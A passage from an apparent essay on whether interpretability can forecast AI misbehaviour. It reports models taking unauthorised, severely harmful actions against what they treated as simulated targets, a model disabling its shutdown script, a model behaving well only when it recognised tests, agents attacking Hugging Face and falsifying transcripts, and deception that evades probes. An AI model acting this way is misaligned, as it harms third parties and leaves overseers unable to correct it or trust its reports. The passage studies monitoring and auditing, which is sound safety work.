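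After the incidents, researchers applied natural language autoencoders to the transcript of Mythos 5. The model described its surroundings as simulated in 234 actions, and for 44 of these the autoencoders' explanations indicated that the surroundings were real. The researchers also questioned the model about possible harm. In 4% of the 2,430 answers in which it described its actions as harmless, the explanations consistently suggested that it was making excuses to continue. But Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the explanations may just describe that text. Anthropic considers these results inconclusive by themselves and trusts the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions more.

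Behavioural experiments gave stronger evidence of the bias. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 pieces of evidence from the incident, one at a time, and the copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement about roughly 1% of them.

The audits had missed this behaviour because Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity test that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. When it built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably too high, because the AI auditor running the test was trying to provoke such actions and the environment was in fact simulated.

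Such behaviour can also occur without a configuration error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another incident, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and it took unauthorised actions online.

Anthropic also missed a chance to forecast the trait from training. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward a model for stopping when a task is impossible. The version without these exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found this version more useful, so Anthropic released it. Later experiments rated biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better. A version trained with more such exercises averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now considers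 leaving out the exercises a mistake.

A persona vector for biased reasoning might have revealed the difference between the two versions, but only if someone had thought to compute one. Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely before the incidents.

In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk due to misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

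The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is indirectly linked to earlier research on model internals. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack and tested nine models in it. None of the eight ordinary Claude models attacked, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat on tasks attacked in 38% of runs. In OpenAI's 2025 study, learning to cheat had also made the toxic persona feature more active. Researchers could test directly whether that feature would have distinguished the version of Opus 4.8 that attacked from the models that did not.

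## How much a decision to deploy can rest on these forecasts

Before Anthropic released Mythos 5, its researchers knew that the model sometimes acted recklessly and that it represented such actions internally as transgressions. How much such a finding should count in a decision to release depends on whether the decision-maker wants it to direct testing, add evidence to behavioural results, justify limits on use, or serve as a guarantee.

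### What each use demands

A forecast needs the least reliability when it is used only to choose what to test. It only has to help testers find failures more often than their own ideas would, and they can check it by running the model. If "@@" had not disrupted Claude 3.5 Haiku's line breaks, the researchers would have lost only the time spent testing it. The main danger is that testers neglect failures that nobody forecast. Barez and colleagues also warn that heavy investment in interpretability could delay ordinary behavioural safeguards.

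A forecast adds evidence only if it contains information that the behavioural results lack. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests and was deliberately choosing the most ethical action in them. When Anthropic's interpretability researchers subtracted a vector for awareness of being tested from the activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%. This showed that the 0% was no reason for confidence, but the 8% does not measure how the model behaves with real users, because the steering removed the awareness only partly and may have disturbed the model in other ways.

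Limits on use include keeping a model off the internet or requiring a person to approve certain actions. A forecast used to set these limits has to identify the conditions under which the model is likely to fail, accurately enough that the remaining uses are acceptably safe. For Mythos 5, the internal finding suggested that the model might continue even when it recognised the harm. Anthropic therefore had a reason to check that its test environments were really cut off from the internet, rather than rely on the model to stop when it encountered a real target. Such a limit works even if the explanation behind it is wrong, but an unnecessary limit makes the model less useful.

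A guarantee has to cover every input the model might receive and every mechanism that might respond to it. The closest examples are proofs about small transformers that find the largest of several numbers, but nobody has similar proofs for a large language model. Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, said in *Interview: Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* (2025) that he saw no realistic way for researchers to understand enough of a model to give "robust guarantees". A summary by the interview's host, Wiblin, is more hopeful about partial understanding. It suggests that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help, as long as other techniques fill the gaps.

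### Why a warning needs less support than an assurance

A single failing input can confirm a warning, whereas an assurance of safety is a claim about all inputs, most of which nobody will ever test. The two also differ in how reliable the method behind them has to be. Let $F$ mean that a model has a serious hidden flaw and $W$ that an internal method raises a warning. Then

$$\frac{P(F\mid W)}{P(\text{not }F\mid W)}=\frac{P(F)}{P(\text{not }F)}\cdot\frac{P(W\mid F)}{P(W\mid \text{not }F)}$$

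Suppose a developer thinks a model has a 5% chance of a serious flaw, and an interpretability method raises a warning for 60% of flawed models and 20% of sound ones. A warning triples the odds, which brings the chance of a flaw to about 14%. Most warnings would therefore be false, but a 14% chance of a serious flaw justifies a few more weeks of testing.

If the method raises no warning, the odds of a flaw halve and its probability falls to about 2.6%. A developer who wants that probability below 0.1% before release would need a method that misses no more than about 1.5% of flawed models, assuming it still raises false alarms for 20% of sound ones. To show this, researchers would have to test the method on about 200 flawed models without a miss. AuditBench has 56 flawed models, built around only 14 behaviours.

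Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines the 1,000 dictionary features that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds none that contributes to deception, and concludes that the model is safer. But the team could have missed a feature with a harmless-looking description. Finding a feature that did contribute to deception would have given the team good reason to act.

### Measurable problems or full understanding

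In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that their team had moved from trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks to working on problems where they could measure progress. They now choose a "proxy task", an objective test on today's models that tracks a larger safety goal. For a project that aims at understanding, the proxy task can be a falsifiable prediction.

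The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason for the change. For much of 2024 the researchers judged autoencoders by how accurately and sparsely they reconstructed activations, but they couldn't tell from a given error how useful an autoencoder was. They learned more by testing probes built on a few of the autoencoders' features, which did poorly on unfamiliar inputs. They attribute the field's successes so far to "highly-incomplete but useful understanding".

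They also recommend trying the simplest method first. In one of their experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved mathematics problems in a computer terminal and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even when the researchers asked it to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. From this, the researchers predicted, without looking at any activations, that a clearer instruction would solve the problem. When they stated that shutdown came first, Gemini always complied. This approach depends on readable reasoning, which has since become less reliable.

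A critic in the comments objects that planning research around a payoff steers people away from scientific breakthroughs, since nobody could have said in advance what Newton's or Darwin's theories would be good for. Nanda and colleagues accept that some researchers in the field should follow their curiosity, but think too many already do. They also acknowledge that proxy tasks can mislead. For example, a lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" would score very well on a test full of such admissions but miss strategic deception.

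In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025), who works at OpenAI, gives a personal defence of full reverse-engineering. Gao argues that someone who knows why a safety method works can better tell which changes will break it. A developer without that knowledge finds out only when the method fails. If Gao is right, full understanding matters most for forecasts about future models.

Gao's main evidence comes from OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), which describes models trained with most of their weights forced to zero. Their circuits for simple tasks were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, "dense" models that predict text about equally well. Disabling only the circuit severely impaired performance, so the model needed it. Gao reports that about half a dozen neurons and attention channels can explain some behaviours. GPT-2's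 circuit for names has over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, for a task of similar complexity.

However, companies deploy dense models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many weights can be explained one at a time in sparse transformers, but not in dense models. OpenAI's researchers have trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations, and Gao expects that such techniques can be extended to explain existing models. But Gao says that every current technique scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding that OpenAI's researchers can devise.

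One reply to Gao is that full human understanding is unattainable. To be certain of any answer about a model, a person would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network invalidates it, which would require understanding the whole network in detail. Backup mechanisms, like those the Harvard team suspected in its bracket models, make even approximate arguments difficult. Another commenter, a mathematician, asks whether there might be a good explanation for each small region of the data but none for all of it. The helix that describes how Claude counts characters may be an example, since it fits poorly on long lines. If explanations are only local in this way, forecasters would need to know where each one stops applying.

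Anthropic's team takes a position between these two. Lindsey writes that its main aim used to be to decompose models into understandable parts and describe how the parts interact. It now gives priority to monitoring models for misalignment they don't express in words and to finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, but it continues to do basic research on how models generalise. A commenter argues that pragmatic methods in general have a problem that also affects monitoring, which is that using an internal signal creates pressure on the model to hide from it. If a developer keeps retraining a model until a probe for deception stops responding, the model may end up deceiving in a way the probe can't detect. The lack of a response is then little evidence of how the model will behave after release.

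### The case against the mechanistic programme

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott reject the attempt to explain models through neurons and circuits. They compare models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing every molecule. They doubt that anyone could reduce the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights take up terabytes, to a paragraph that a person can keep in mind. Any such summary would leave out the edge cases, where risks often arise.

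They also point to a poor record of findings that weakened or disappeared when the data or task changed. In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT, but the pattern vanished when they used a different dataset. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the components involved in one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, but those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

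The argument about edge cases is the most serious one against forecasting, and the experiments with brackets and computer code support it. But a forecast rarely needs a summary of the whole model. The prediction about "@@" required only an account of how Claude counts characters, and it led researchers to an edge case that ordinary tests would probably have missed.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite DeepMind's finding that sparse autoencoders did worse at detecting harmful requests than a simple probe on the model's activations. This counts against learned dictionaries such as sparse autoencoders, but not against using a model's internals to detect such requests. That is consistent with Hendrycks and Hiscott's preference for representation engineering, which works with patterns of activity across many neurons, such as refusal directions and persona vectors. However, Barez and colleagues report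 that steering vectors often work less well on tasks that are related to the original one but distinct from it, so representation engineering doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs.

In comparing these forecasts with weather forecasting, Hendrycks and Hiscott don't discuss how forecasters earn trust. Meteorologists earned it by issuing forecasts every day and scoring them against what happened. No interpretability method has a comparable record.

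### Whether anyone can predict an agent without running it

Park (2022), in *The limited upside of interpretability*, offers a more general reason for doubt. Let $F$ be one step of an AI agent and its environment together, and $s_0$ the state in which they start. After $t$ steps the state is

$$s_t=F^{\,t}(s_0)$$

which means applying $F$ $t$ times. For some systems there is a shortcut. Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without simulating each day in between. A system is computationally irreducible if no simplified model can skip the intermediate steps.

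Park argues that advanced AI agents will plausibly be irreducible, as ecosystems seem to be, because many parts of the agent and its surroundings affect one another. If so, the most efficient way to predict what an agent will do in a given environment is to run it in that exact environment. Simple models based on sound principles could still make reliable but limited predictions. Evolutionary theory, for example, predicts that most sexually reproducing species will have about as many males as females, but simple models like this can't predict most of an organism's traits.

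In a reply, Erik Jenner accepted that nobody will predict an advanced AI's actions in detail without running it, but argued that some facts about its internals might be easy to obtain and still support important coarse predictions. For example, someone who roughly understood how the chess program AlphaZero works could predict that it will win, but not which moves it will make. Jenner also imagined researchers finding a computation that seems to check whether an AI is still in a test environment, then changing its result and seeing the AI start trying to scam simulated people. Jenner called this scenario unrealistically optimistic. Park agreed that running the AI is the best source of information, and recommended making such experiments safer, as high-security laboratories do for research on dangerous viruses. Park remained somewhat pessimistic about coarse predictions from internals.

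The Sonnet 4.5 audit, three years after Jenner's example, came fairly close to it. The audit also supports part of Park's argument, because although the researchers used their knowledge of the model's internals to choose the experiment, they still had to run the steered model to learn that it misbehaved about 8% of the time.

Irreducibility is a conjecture about AI agents that Park supports by analogy with biology. If true, it would limit behavioural testing too. Developers can't run a model in its exact deployment environment before deployment, so every test is a simplified version of what will happen. For example, Anthropic could have repeated its tests of Mythos 5 many more times without learning how the model would behave in the later incidents, because none of the tests recreated such a situation.

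### Where the disagreement lies

The dispute is partly about whether large models can be usefully simplified. Cammarata later found that most neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function, which weakens Hendrycks and Hiscott's earlier claim that large models are hard to describe. But a description can be readable without predicting anything about the model's behaviour. To settle the matter, researchers would have to repeat Friedman and colleagues' comparison on a large model.

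Researchers also disagree about whether partial understanding predicts anything that testing misses. It sometimes has, as in the Sonnet 4.5 audit and the search for a planted motive by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. But in AuditBench, varied prompts worked best, and Barez and colleagues cite another study in which activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, gave AI investigators no clear advantage. Developers looking for behaviour that shows up in ordinary answers should therefore try varied prompts first.

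There is least evidence on whether predictions still hold after further training. Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in the original training, so descriptions of neurons may remain accurate after an update. Forecasts of behaviour are less likely to stay accurate, since a very short round of training reversed most of the misalignment in OpenAI's insecure-code model. Removing a harmful mechanism can also invalidate the analysis that located it, for instance if a backup pathway takes over.

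Agents are harder to forecast because errors accumulate over long tasks. Suppose a simplified model chooses the same action as the original on 99% of steps, and its errors are independent. It will match the original throughout a 200-step task only about 13% of the time ($0.99^{200}\approx0.13$). A coarse forecast, such as one of the final result, may still hold because different sequences of actions can lead to the same result, but researchers have to test this on complete tasks.

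*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) examines the reports on the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and finds no sign that anyone looked at the model's internals. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI and relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts. METR found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. Henry sees this as a reason to read activations, which don't depend on what an agent chooses to write. However, OpenAI says that its existing monitor of written reasoning, which was not running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Henry also quotes DeepMind's view that most interpretability techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", including those of agents with long chains of thought. The incident therefore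 shows a need for better interpretability tools, but it is not evidence that current ones would have predicted the attack.

### A checklist for judging a forecast

A developer can use almost any forecast to choose tests, but should ask the following questions before treating a forecast as evidence about safety or basing a limit on it.

1. Did the forecaster write it down before the test? The written version should include the direction of the forecast and the threshold for acting on it.
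2. On which shifts did researchers check the simplification? "Out-of-distribution" is too vague an answer. The forecaster should name each shift and give the result for it.
3. Which baseline did it beat? If the model's own confidence, a text classifier or a few altered prompts predict failures as well, the developer can use those instead.
4. How many predictions failed? The forecaster should report every attempt, counting missed failures and false alarms separately.
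5. Does it still hold after an update? The developer should repeat the original test cases whenever the model's weights change, and also when it gains new tools, new instructions or longer tasks. Until then, the forecast applies only to the earlier version.
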